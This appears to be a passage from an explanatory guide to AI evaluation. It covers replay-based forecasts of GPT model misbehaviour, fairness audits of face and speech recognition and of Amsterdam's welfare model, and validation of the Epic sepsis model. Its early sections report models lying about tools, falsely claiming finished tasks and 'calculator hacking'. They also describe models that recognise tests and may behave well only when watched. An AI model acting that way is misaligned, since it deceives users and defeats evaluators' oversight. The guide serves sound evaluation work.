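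Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after automatically removing identifying details. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of three earlier models. The team tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to falsely claiming to have finished a task.

For GPT-5.4, they registered their forecasts before seeing the results. They filed a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and filed a second set, the one they report, on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. After seeing the results, they corrected two errors in the figures for the rival methods, and both corrections made their own method look worse by comparison.

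### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 across the models studied. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of either 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000. The rates that Williams and colleagues list for GPT-5.4 also give a median error of about a factor of 1.5.

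Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 also gives a median error of about 1.5. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, and it did no better on average in the main test that the team had registered. The old rates were hard to improve on as predictions because many of them had hardly changed between the two models.

The simulation was more useful where rates did change. In the 11 categories where the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, its forecast was closer than the old rate in eight. Lying about tools, for example, rose from 65 to 207 replies in 100,000, and the forecast was 198. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted a fall from 11 to 1.7 in 100,000, but the rate rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

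To find the causes of the errors, the team also used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. Apart from chance, any change in its behaviour then had to come from differences between the simulated product and the real one. Those product differences explained most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

The simulation predicted the direction of change better than the Challenging Prompts did. Across three releases, the rate of a given kind of banned content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted a rise or fall in 12 of them, and the Challenging Prompts in seven. Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses were for extremism, where the prompts produced no failures from any model and so predicted no change.

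Less evidence supports the audit for new kinds of misbehaviour. A later test on a simulation of GPT-5.1 showed that the audit would have caught calculator hacking before the model's release. But calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, is only one behaviour, and a fairly common one. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A behaviour with that frequency would appear once on average in a sample of 200,000 replies, and 37% of such samples wouldn't contain it at all.

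### Users who cannot react

The main limit of replaying conversations is that the recorded users were responding to the old model, so they cannot answer the new model's questions or challenge or act on its false claims. Williams and colleagues generated one reply per conversation and saw no meaningful improvement when they tried simulating more. Another model can play the user, but evaluators then need to check how closely it resembles real users.

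People also change what they ask for. If a new model is much better at tax returns, more people may ask it for help with them, but the old logs will contain few such requests.

The team got some idea of how much this matters by comparing GPT-5.4's behaviour in its own real conversations, which contain users' reactions to it, with its behaviour in conversations taken from GPT-5.2. The remaining error of up to 2.5 times comes largely from the difference between the two sets of conversations. But GPT-5.4 was a modest step from GPT-5.2 and was used in the same product, and the team warns against assuming that the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do. Using recent conversations should help, because they are closer to what the new model will receive.

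### Replaying the work of coding agents

A coding agent reads files, runs programs and calls other services, sometimes hundreds of times in one task. The files may have changed since the original session, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools. They replayed about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had worked with a coding agent, with GPT-5.5 in place of GPT-5.4. The imitating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time and a database of past tool responses, and it had read-only access to network services.

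To check realism, the team showed a judge model the real and simulated endings of a session and asked it to pick the real one. The judge chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the extra aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them; guessing would give 50%. The judge was GPT-5.4, so a better judge might still spot differences. When the team replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4, rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones. This suggests that the imitation tools work, but it doesn't test how well the method forecasts a new model's behaviour. All the sessions came from OpenAI's staff and involved work for which the team had a full copy of the code.

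### WildChat as a substitute for private logs

Outside evaluators rarely have access to a company's logs, but they can use WildChat, a public set of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Their predictions of misbehavior were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

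This is a surprisingly good result for such old data. An outside evaluator could use it to tell common failures from rare ones, but it is too rough to support a claim that a failure rate is below some limit. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll added two older models to the analysis and found that errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely tied to agents' work as in the others.

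Outside evaluators also can't usually see a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before replying. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1 when the marker couldn't see the chain of thought, though this difference could be due to chance.

WildChat also lets researchers compare models across companies, which can't share private logs with each other. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies reply to 10,000 of its prompts, and an OpenAI model judged the replies. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in artificial scenarios, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both may mostly be picking up common faults such as made-up facts, even though Petri targets more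 serious ones. They also acknowledge that the judge might favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer in the test than it is in use. Tests often contain obvious clues, such as exam-style questions, a tidy set of files or a scenario in which misbehaving is unusually easy.

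Williams and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.2 could distinguish tests from real use by having a separate copy of the model classify complete conversations. It labelled 99% to 100% of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people trying out the model or doing schoolwork.

Recognising a test when asked is different from noticing one unprompted, so the team also searched the model's chain of thought for statements that it was being tested. The model explicitly reasoned this in 27% of tests for scheming, meaning covert pursuit of its own aims, compared with 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones. In a set of competition mathematics problems, the separate copy identified nearly every test, but the model never mentioned in its reasoning that its alignment was being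 tested. This omission does not matter in mathematics, because a model can hardly fake a correct proof, but in a test of honesty the model might notice the test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

Realistic cases help because they contain the vague requests, typing errors and missing details that occur in real use. They don't need to be random to have this benefit, since a hard prompt from a real log is as realistic as an easy one. The result for simulated conversations is somewhat too favourable, though, because GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations, while a new model's history would contain another model's replies.

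An evaluator who has to write test cases can mix them with real ones and ask a model which are tests. If the model can tell them apart, its reasoning may show which clues to remove. In the study, the clues were mostly in the format, such as a request to produce a file called "solution.py". If the model can't tell them apart, the written cases are probably more realistic, though a stronger model may find clues it missed.

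## Measuring performance for each group of people

Reporting only average performance can be misleading, even when the test cases are realistic. Suppose a system gets 95% of 900 cases from one group right and 65% of 100 cases from another. It is right in 920 of 1,000 cases, so its overall accuracy is 92%, which hides the 35% error rate for the smaller group. Disaggregated evaluation means reporting performance separately for each subgroup, where a subgroup is any part of the cases or users.

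The best-known example is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess gender from a photograph, using pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The highest error rate among the programs was 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.7% for darker-skinned women. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 study showing that companies named in audits like this one later fixed their products.

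Since then, face recognition has become far more accurate, and government laboratories test it for police forces. Gaps between groups remain, and in some ways they are harder to measure now, because errors are rarer and detecting them takes a larger test.

### Choosing the groups

Users can be divided into groups in endless ways, and most divisions would show no difference in performance. It makes sense to start with the groups that errors would harm most and those where there is a known reason to expect errors. For example, speakers of African American English use "be" for habitual actions, as in "she be working", and *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) describes a study in which speech recognisers failed to handle this usage. An evaluator who knows this can test such sentences as well as compare speakers by race.

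Knowing who suffers from each error also helps. When police search a database of photographs for an unknown suspect and the software returns the wrong face, the error puts the person in the database at risk. The evaluator therefore needs to know which groups' faces the software wrongly returns, as well as whose pictures the police submit.

Evaluators should write down the list of groups before they see any results. Otherwise they could choose groups that make the system look good or bad.

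### How many cases each group needs

If a system gets 40 of 50 cases from a group right, its measured accuracy is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from about 67% to 89%. For an expected rate p and a margin of error d, the number of cases needed is roughly

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

An evaluator needs about 246 cases (3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05²) to measure a rate of about 80% to within 5 points. Measuring the difference between two groups with rates of about 80% to within 5 points takes about 492 cases from each group, because both estimates contribute error.

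Some measures use only some of the cases. The rate of missed diagnoses, for example, includes only people who have the disease, so if 3% of a group has it, an evaluator would have to test about 8,200 people to find 246 who do. A random sample of users will rarely contain enough people from a small group, so the evaluator can recruit a fixed number from each group and then weight the results to get the overall rate, as with the hard and easy cases in the previous section.

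### A police face search at four thresholds

Gaps in performance between groups depend on the operating threshold, so evaluators should measure them at the threshold in use and at nearby thresholds. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports results for the Cognitec software that British police use to search custody photographs. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them in a database of about 180,000 custody photographs. In 3,914 searches the volunteer was not in the database, so any match above the threshold was false.

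| Threshold | Right person found, when in the database | False matches: white women | White men | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

At 0.80, the rate for all Black volunteers was 5.5%, which describes both the women and the men poorly. Evaluators therefore examine intersections, the groups formed by combining two or more characteristics. The drawback is that these groups are smaller. Dividing these volunteers by sex and three ethnic groups leaves between 45 and 86 people in each group, and adding four age bands would leave about 16.

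The 95% interval for Black women at 0.80 is about 5% to 15%. This is wide for roughly 600 searches because they involved only 60 women, and a woman who resembles somebody in the database probably does so in most of her photographs.

Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false matches but created a different gap between groups. When the right person was in the database, the software found 98% of Asian volunteers, 91% of white volunteers and 87% of Black volunteers.

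The police have not disclosed their threshold. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that at the police setting the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches. Judging by the laboratory's results, that setting is probably about 0.80 or lower. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that police chiefs raised the threshold after learning of the bias in September 2024, then reversed the decision a month later. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%, and forces complained of losing leads. In the laboratory, moving from 0.80 to 0.90 lowered the rate of correct matches by only 7 percentage points. So either most of the lost leads pointed to the wrong people, or real images from street cameras score much lower than clear photographs even for the right person. The police would need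 to know which before deciding that the higher threshold lost too many useful leads.

The test probably understates how often false matches occur at any given threshold. The police database holds about 19 million photographs, around 100 times as many as the laboratory searched, and a larger database is more likely to contain a lookalike.

A group's share of the false matches also depends on whom the police search for. The National Physical Laboratory found that, with equal numbers of searches for each group and a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top false candidates and white men 4%. When it weighted the searches to match arrests, the figures were 9% and 29%. Black women had the higher error rate in both calculations, but white men made up a larger share of the errors in the second because police search for them more often.

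Newer software may be less biased. The police were using version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when 5.9 was current, and Cognitec told Biometric Update that its upgrades had greatly reduced bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The Home Office has bought a different algorithm, but in November 2026 police inspectors still reported bias in searches of this kind, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). The inspectors also met investigators who did not know that a match is a lead, not evidence.

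### When a test is too small to show a gap

Live face recognition compares passers-by with a watchlist. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used video of the same 401 volunteers walking past police cameras, about ten times each. At a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used, the software produced seven false alerts, which involved an Asian man, a Black man and a Black woman. The group averages imply that five of the seven involved the woman.

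The laboratory classed the software as equitable at this threshold because the differences between groups were not statistically significant. This rule is weak because smaller tests are easier to pass. Police guidance suggests a limit of one false alert per 1,000 passers-by. With a watchlist of 18,000 faces, the estimated rate for Black women is about 0.8 per 1,000, but the true rate could be more than twice the limit. At a threshold of 50, ten people had false alerts, the gap between groups was significant, and the estimated rate for Black women rose to 2.7 per 1,000.

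Essex Police (2026) told the public that neither this study nor one by Cambridge University had found evidence of disproportionate false identification. That statement omits the results at 50 and below. At 55, the test was so small that it could reveal only a very large gap. An evaluator should instead set the largest acceptable gap in advance, just as one sets the largest acceptable loss in a claim, and call the result inconclusive if the interval extends beyond it.

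A group that the software recognises well may still have grounds for complaint. Computer Weekly reports that the Cambridge study found the system significantly more likely to identify Black participants correctly. One of the study's researchers pointed out that a Black offender on the watchlist is therefore more likely to be caught than a white one.

### Allowing for many comparisons

The more groups an evaluator compares, the more likely it is that one will look bad by chance. If 20 independent comparisons each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

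The Holm–Bonferroni method limits the chance of any false alarm across a set of comparisons to 5%. It uses each comparison's p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one measured if the groups did not really differ. With 12 comparisons, the evaluator sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11 and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. The National Physical Laboratory made no such correction to the 12 main comparisons in its Cognitec test. With the correction, the differences by ethnicity, by age and between Black women and Black men remain statistically significant, but the overall difference in false matches between women and men (p = 0.025) does not.

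A stricter standard also makes real gaps easier to miss, as the laboratory points out. When a missed gap could lead to wrongful arrests, an evaluator might reasonably treat an uncorrected result as a reason to collect more data. Bellibatlu and colleagues account for this risk in their method for checking medical software before release. The method combines intervals with the Holm–Bonferroni correction and returns "pass", "fail" or "inconclusive". On records of 99,492 hospital stays of people with diabetes, their test model clearly failed, with an AUC that differed between groups by 0.262. On a survey of 4,096 people, the result was inconclusive.

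### Speech recognition by accent

Evaluators of speech recognition software calculate its word error rate by counting the words it gets wrong, leaves out or adds, and dividing by the number of words spoken. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) reports this rate for four commercial systems on recordings from the Pacific Northwest of the United States. The average rate was 15% for Caucasian American speakers, 20% for African American speakers, 21% for Yakama speakers and 23% for ChicanX speakers.

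The averages combine products that differ widely. IBM's system had a 21% error rate for both African American and Caucasian American speakers, while Amazon's had rates of 9% and 7% respectively. A buyer who looked only for the smallest gap between these two groups would choose IBM's system, which makes more than twice as many errors for African American speakers as Amazon's. Evaluators should therefore report each group's error rate alongside the gap.

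Newer products do not reliably close the gap. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. The systems did consistently well on mainstream US English. For minority accents, the word error rate sometimes rose from one generation of systems to the next, by as much as 65 percentage points. A buyer who tested an earlier version on its customers' accents would have to repeat the test after an upgrade.

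### Language models and the people who ask

Public rankings of language models mostly reflect the people who chose to take part. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 135,634 votes from LMArena, a website where visitors compare replies from two models. About 30% of the prompts concerned software and AI. Over 1,000 were just greetings, but users still picked a winner for 79% of these. The models' order changed from topic to topic, so the overall winner may be a poor choice for a particular task, such as planning a trip.

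Measuring performance by topic does not measure it for each group of people, however. People with different backgrounds also ask different questions. If users with less schooling get worse answers, they may be asking harder questions, or the model may be handling their wording badly. An evaluator can distinguish these explanations by asking the same questions with different wording.

In a hypothetical test, 500 questions each appear once in fluent English and once in a learner's English. The model gets 400 right in both versions, 45 only in the fluent version, 15 only in the learner version and 40 in neither. Its accuracy is 89% for fluent English and 83% for learners' English. The 95% interval for the 6-point gap is about 3 to 9 points. If the two versions used separate sets of 500 questions, the interval would be about 2 to 10 points, because differences in difficulty between the sets would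 add uncertainty. Real learners should write the learner versions, since a model asked to imitate them may make mistakes that learners don't.

### Estimating performance in small groups

Some groups will never supply 246 cases. One answer is partial pooling, which moves a small group's estimate towards the overall average. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, describe it as a compromise between treating all groups as identical and estimating each from its own data alone. A simple version is:

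pooled estimate = w × (group's rate) + (1 − w) × (overall rate)

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the groups' true rates, which the evaluator estimates from all the groups together. s² is the sampling variance of the group's own rate, which shrinks as the group gets larger.

Suppose a helpline's assistant is right 85% of the time overall, and τ is 5 points. It answers 14 of 20 questions from Welsh speakers correctly (70%). The sampling variance is 0.85 × 0.15 / 20, or 0.0064, so w is 0.28 and the pooled estimate is 81%. The assistant also scores 70% for Polish speakers, but on 200 questions, so w is 0.80 and the pooled estimate is 73%. The Polish result is strong evidence of a problem, but with only 20 questions, the Welsh result could easily be bad luck.

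Pooling makes estimates more accurate on average, but it can hide the failure an evaluator is looking for. If the assistant really gets only 70% of Welsh questions right, the pooled estimate of 81% is badly wrong because the group is small. Bi and colleagues warn that too much pooling biases the estimate. It makes sense to print the raw count beside the pooled figure and to collect more Welsh questions before deciding there is no problem.

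### When group labels are missing

Many organisations don't record their users' ethnicity, education or first language, and some are not legally allowed to. The most reliable way to get this information is to recruit volunteers who report their own characteristics, as the National Physical Laboratory did. However, volunteers may differ from ordinary users. The laboratory's volunteers were police cadets and people from agencies for actors and extras.

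Evaluators can sometimes use location as a proxy for group membership. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes a retailer whose face recognition system led staff to confront innocent customers. US regulators banned the retailer from using the technology in its stores for five years, partly because false-positive rates were higher in stores serving mostly Black and Asian communities. This comparison cannot prove that the software treats individuals differently, since the stores may have had different cameras, but it did show that these communities were harmed more.

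Evaluators can also guess each person's group from their name or address. Wrong guesses usually make a gap look smaller. In an invented example, a system is 90% accurate for group A and 70% for group B, the groups are equally large, and the guesses are right 80% of the time in each. The people labelled B are then 80% B and 20% A, with an average accuracy of 74%, and those labelled A average 86%, so the measured gap is 12 points instead of 20. Evaluators who know how often the guesses are wrong can correct the measured gap, provided that wrong guesses are no more common when the system makes a mistake than when it is right.

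In other cases the labels exist, but outsiders are not allowed to see them. When the journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports examined a welfare model in Amsterdam, it wrote the tests, and the city ran them on its own records and returned only totals for each group. This protects privacy, but outsiders have to trust the city's figures.

### Searching for weak groups that nobody named

Automated searches look for groups that an evaluator didn't think to list. One common method clusters the test cases by content and ranks the clusters by error rate. Another builds a decision tree, repeatedly splitting the cases on whichever recorded feature best separates right answers from wrong ones. The tree might end with a group such as "messages over 300 words, sent from a phone, about two children", which few people would have thought to test.

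Such searches also flag groups that look weak only by chance. Suppose a system is 90% accurate for every group, and a search examines 1,000 separate groups of 50 cases each. By chance, the system will score 80% or less on about 25 groups, and around 74% on the worst. An ordinary 95% confidence interval for the worst group would run from about 60% to 84%, wrongly excluding the true accuracy of 90%. Bi and colleagues explain that such intervals overstate the evidence when an analyst uses the same data to find a group and to test it.

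The standard remedy is to search one part of the data for groups with suspicious scores, write down the rule that defines each group, and test those rules on fresh cases. A group that scored 74% by chance should score about 90% the second time. An evaluator who retests ten groups still has to correct for ten comparisons. Rare groups may hardly appear in the second set, so the evaluator may have to collect more cases that fit the rule.

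Evaluators can also check whether another search finds the same groups. Jung and colleagues sorted LMArena's prompts into 400 clusters, a compromise between having precise topics and having enough votes in each, and arranged these into broader categories. They repeated this with different numbers of clusters and compared which prompts fell into the categories where model rankings differed most and least from the overall ranking. The results agreed for 86% of prompts. This is reassuring, but two searches of the same data can both find the same chance pattern.

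### Why measures of fairness conflict

It may be impossible to make an AI system's results equal across groups on every measure. In this invented example, a tool flags people for a check, and the problem it is meant to detect is more common in group A.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People with the problem | 400 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 320 | 80 |
| False flags | 80 | 20 |
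| Share of problems caught | 80% | 80% |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 80% |
| Share of people without the problem who are flagged | 80 of 600 = 13.3% | 20 of 900 = 2.2% |

A flag means the same thing in both groups, and the tool catches the same share of problems. Yet an innocent person in group A is six times as likely to be flagged. To give group B the same false-positive rate, the tool would have to flag 120 innocent people there, and then only 40% of group B's flags would be right. The reason lies in the definitions:

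false-positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × sensitivity

If the base rate, or prevalence (p), differs between groups but the positive predictive value (PPV) and false-negative rate are equal, the false-positive rate must differ. Bellibatlu and colleagues credit this result to Chouldechova (2017).

A similar conflict arises for tools that give risk scores. If scores are calibrated in a group, their average equals the base rate p. Suppose that people with the problem have an average score of a in both groups, and people without it have an average of b. Then in each group

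p = p × a + (1 − p) × b

For given values of a and b, only one value of p satisfies this equation, unless prediction is perfect (a is 1 and b is 0). So if scores are calibrated for two groups with different base rates, and prediction isn't perfect, the groups must differ in their average score among people with the problem, among people without it, or both.

Full equality on all the measures is mathematically impossible, but a more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* therefore overstates the conflict a little when it compares it to whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another.

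Evaluators should choose a measure based on how the tool's output affects people. If a flag leads to a stressful investigation, the false-positive rate matters most, because it is the chance that an innocent person will be flagged. If a flag brings extra medical care, the evaluator should look mainly at the cases the tool misses. If a doctor reads the score as a probability and weighs it against other evidence, calibration matters most. Each choice is partly a value judgement, and people affected by the tool may have good reasons to disagree with the evaluator's choice.

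Evaluators also need to check the recorded outcome. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe a health model that used spending as a measure of need. Black patients had less access to care, so less was spent on them, and the model underestimated their need. Its scores were well calibrated within each group, but they predicted spending rather than need.

### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam faced this choice with Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation. The city wanted fewer investigations, with more of them justified, and less bias than its caseworkers showed. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant and left out sex, nationality and age. Lighthouse Reports obtained these results for the first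 version:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on three measures and against Dutch applicants on the fourth. The figures imply that investigators had judged about 60% of the non-Dutch applications in these data worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones, so some conflict between the measures was unavoidable.

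The city chose to equalise the third measure to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. This choice is defensible, but the fourth measure is closer to what an honest applicant would want to know, and the gap between groups was much wider on that measure.

To reduce the bias, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications worth investigating, they gave less weight to those from people with non-Western nationalities and more to those from people with Western nationalities. They did the reverse for the other applications. In a new test, the gap on the chosen measure nearly disappeared, but the gap in the share of wrong flags grew. Parents, whom the city had not examined as a group, also fared worse relative to other applicants than before. The City of Amsterdam announced in a public register that the model treated groups more equally than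 the city's existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

The city then ran a live pilot on nearly 1,600 applications in the summer of 2023. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction, with Dutch applicants now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more likely than men. The model also led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city ended the project that November, after spending roughly €500,000 on it and a further €35,000 on consultants.

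Nobody has established why the bias changed direction. The model also flagged far too many people, because more than half of its training cases had been worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports notes that a higher threshold could have fixed the excess flagging but would not explain the change in bias.

Chance may have contributed to the difference. If half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women (invented rates that give the same 22% relative difference), the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about 1 percentage point in the women's favour to 5 points against them. The correction may also have fitted the 2021 and 2022 applicants better than the 2023 applicants.

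The investigators' judgements are another possible cause. The city's analysis had found that caseworkers, too, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. A flag counts as wrong only when an investigator finds nothing, so if investigators looked harder for faults in migrants' applications, fewer flags on those applications would count as wrong. The model would then appear biased against Dutch applicants even if it treated everyone alike. To test this, the city could have asked several investigators to judge the same applications with names and nationalities removed.

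After the pilot, Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers.

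## Testing at a new site and explaining a drop

Amsterdam's welfare model looked almost unbiased on past applications but then failed a live pilot in the same city. Conditions usually change much more when a model moves to another city or hospital. External validation means testing a finished model on data from a site that was not involved in building it.

One of the most closely studied examples is the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals have used to find patients at risk of sepsis. Sepsis is a severe response to infection that damages the organs, and patients are more likely to survive if they get antibiotics early.

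### Steps in an external validation

The evaluator first freezes the model by fixing its version, settings and operating threshold before seeing any results. If staff adjust the threshold until the results look good, the figures will probably overstate how well the model will perform on the next group of patients.

The next step is to map the hospital's data to the model's inputs, because each hospital stores data differently. A blood glucose of 5.5 in a hospital that uses millimoles per litre is about 99 in one that uses milligrams per decilitre. A model built for milligrams per decilitre would read the 5.5 as life-threateningly low, even though the patient is healthy. A mapping mistake can look like a bad model, so it helps to trace a few patients' data by hand from their records to their scores.

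The test should include every eligible case from a set period, rather than hand-picked cases, with a count of any exclusions. If possible, the model should run silently, with its scores hidden from staff, because alerts can change patients' care and therefore the outcomes recorded in the test.

Finally, the evaluator compares three things with the figures from the original site: discrimination (how well the scores rank patients, usually measured by the AUC), calibration, and the number of alerts staff would have to handle.

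Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, took these steps with a revised version of the Epic model at Mass General Brigham's nine hospitals. They matched each input to its local equivalent and treated a blank entry for oxygen delivery as room air. The model then ran silently from March to August 2024, with its version and calibration unchanged, and scored patients in 198,494 hospital visits.

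The model discriminated at least as well as Epic had reported, with an AUC of 0.89 compared with Epic's 0.84 to 0.88. Its calibration was worse. The average gap between predicted and observed risk was 5 percentage points, which is large when only 2.9% of visits involve sepsis. A model that gave every patient a risk of zero would have had a gap of 2.9 points. The alert load was also heavy. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases and false alarms, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases but flagged 21% of visits, or about 250 patients a day across the nine hospitals. About one in nine of those patients had sepsis.

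This was a fair test of how the model would perform if the hospitals started using it. It was not strictly an external validation, because the hospitals had first trained the model on about 250,000 of their own earlier visits.

### Epic's figures and the Michigan test

Epic Systems sells patient-record software to more than half of US hospitals. It built its original sepsis model on 405,000 patient encounters. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

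Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays. The AUC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). Only 843 of the flagged stays involved sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

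Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold and had not tuned the model as a hospital would. It added that the model would probably have identified those 183 patients, whom staff might otherwise have missed.

The objection about the threshold is weak because Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8, a higher one would have missed more cases, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold. The 183 patients are a better argument, since an alert might have saved some of their lives. But staff would have had to deal with about 38 flagged stays for each of those patients.

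The two sides also disagreed about what the model should predict. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria close to those of US health agencies. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was imprecise and not useful to hospitals or patients.

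### Predicting what doctors already know

A later study at the same hospital suggests how much such choices matter. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) scored the original model three times on 77,582 hospital stays, each time using predictions from a different part of the stay.

| Predictions included | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Flagged stays with sepsis |
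|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before that point and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing. The model's inputs included treatments such as antibiotics, so its score could rise because a doctor had already suspected sepsis, a problem researchers call label leakage. In 85% of the sepsis cases, some sign of treatment came before the patient met the criteria. Part of the fall may instead be due to having less information about patients early in a stay.

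The hospital and the model were the same in all three rows, yet the AUC varied by more than the gap between Epic's figures and the 0.63 from 2021. Much of that gap may therefore come from the definition and timing of sepsis rather than from anything unusual about Michigan's patients. Applying Epic's original definition to Michigan's records would test this directly.

The model's performance also varied by site. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* (Malcom) describes a study in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that in two Houston emergency departments the model caught 14.7% of cases within a six-hour window and gave a median warning of zero minutes. This result also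 depends on the window. Over the whole stay, the model caught 41.5% of cases, and 1,703 of the 6,633 alerts that the study counted as false were for patients who had sepsis at some other time in their stay.

TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports on a review that pooled external tests of several Epic tools and found an average AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model. Epic replied that most of those tests evaluated its first-generation models.

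A model with a modest AUC can still be useful. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, reported that emergency patients whose care teams saw the Epic alerts got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital than patients who received usual care.

### The revised model

Epic released a revised model in 2022. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, the company had started work on the revision in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan study appeared. Epic replaced its definition of sepsis with Sepsis-3, an international standard that requires a suspected infection and worsening organ function. Hospitals can also train the revised model on their own past patients.

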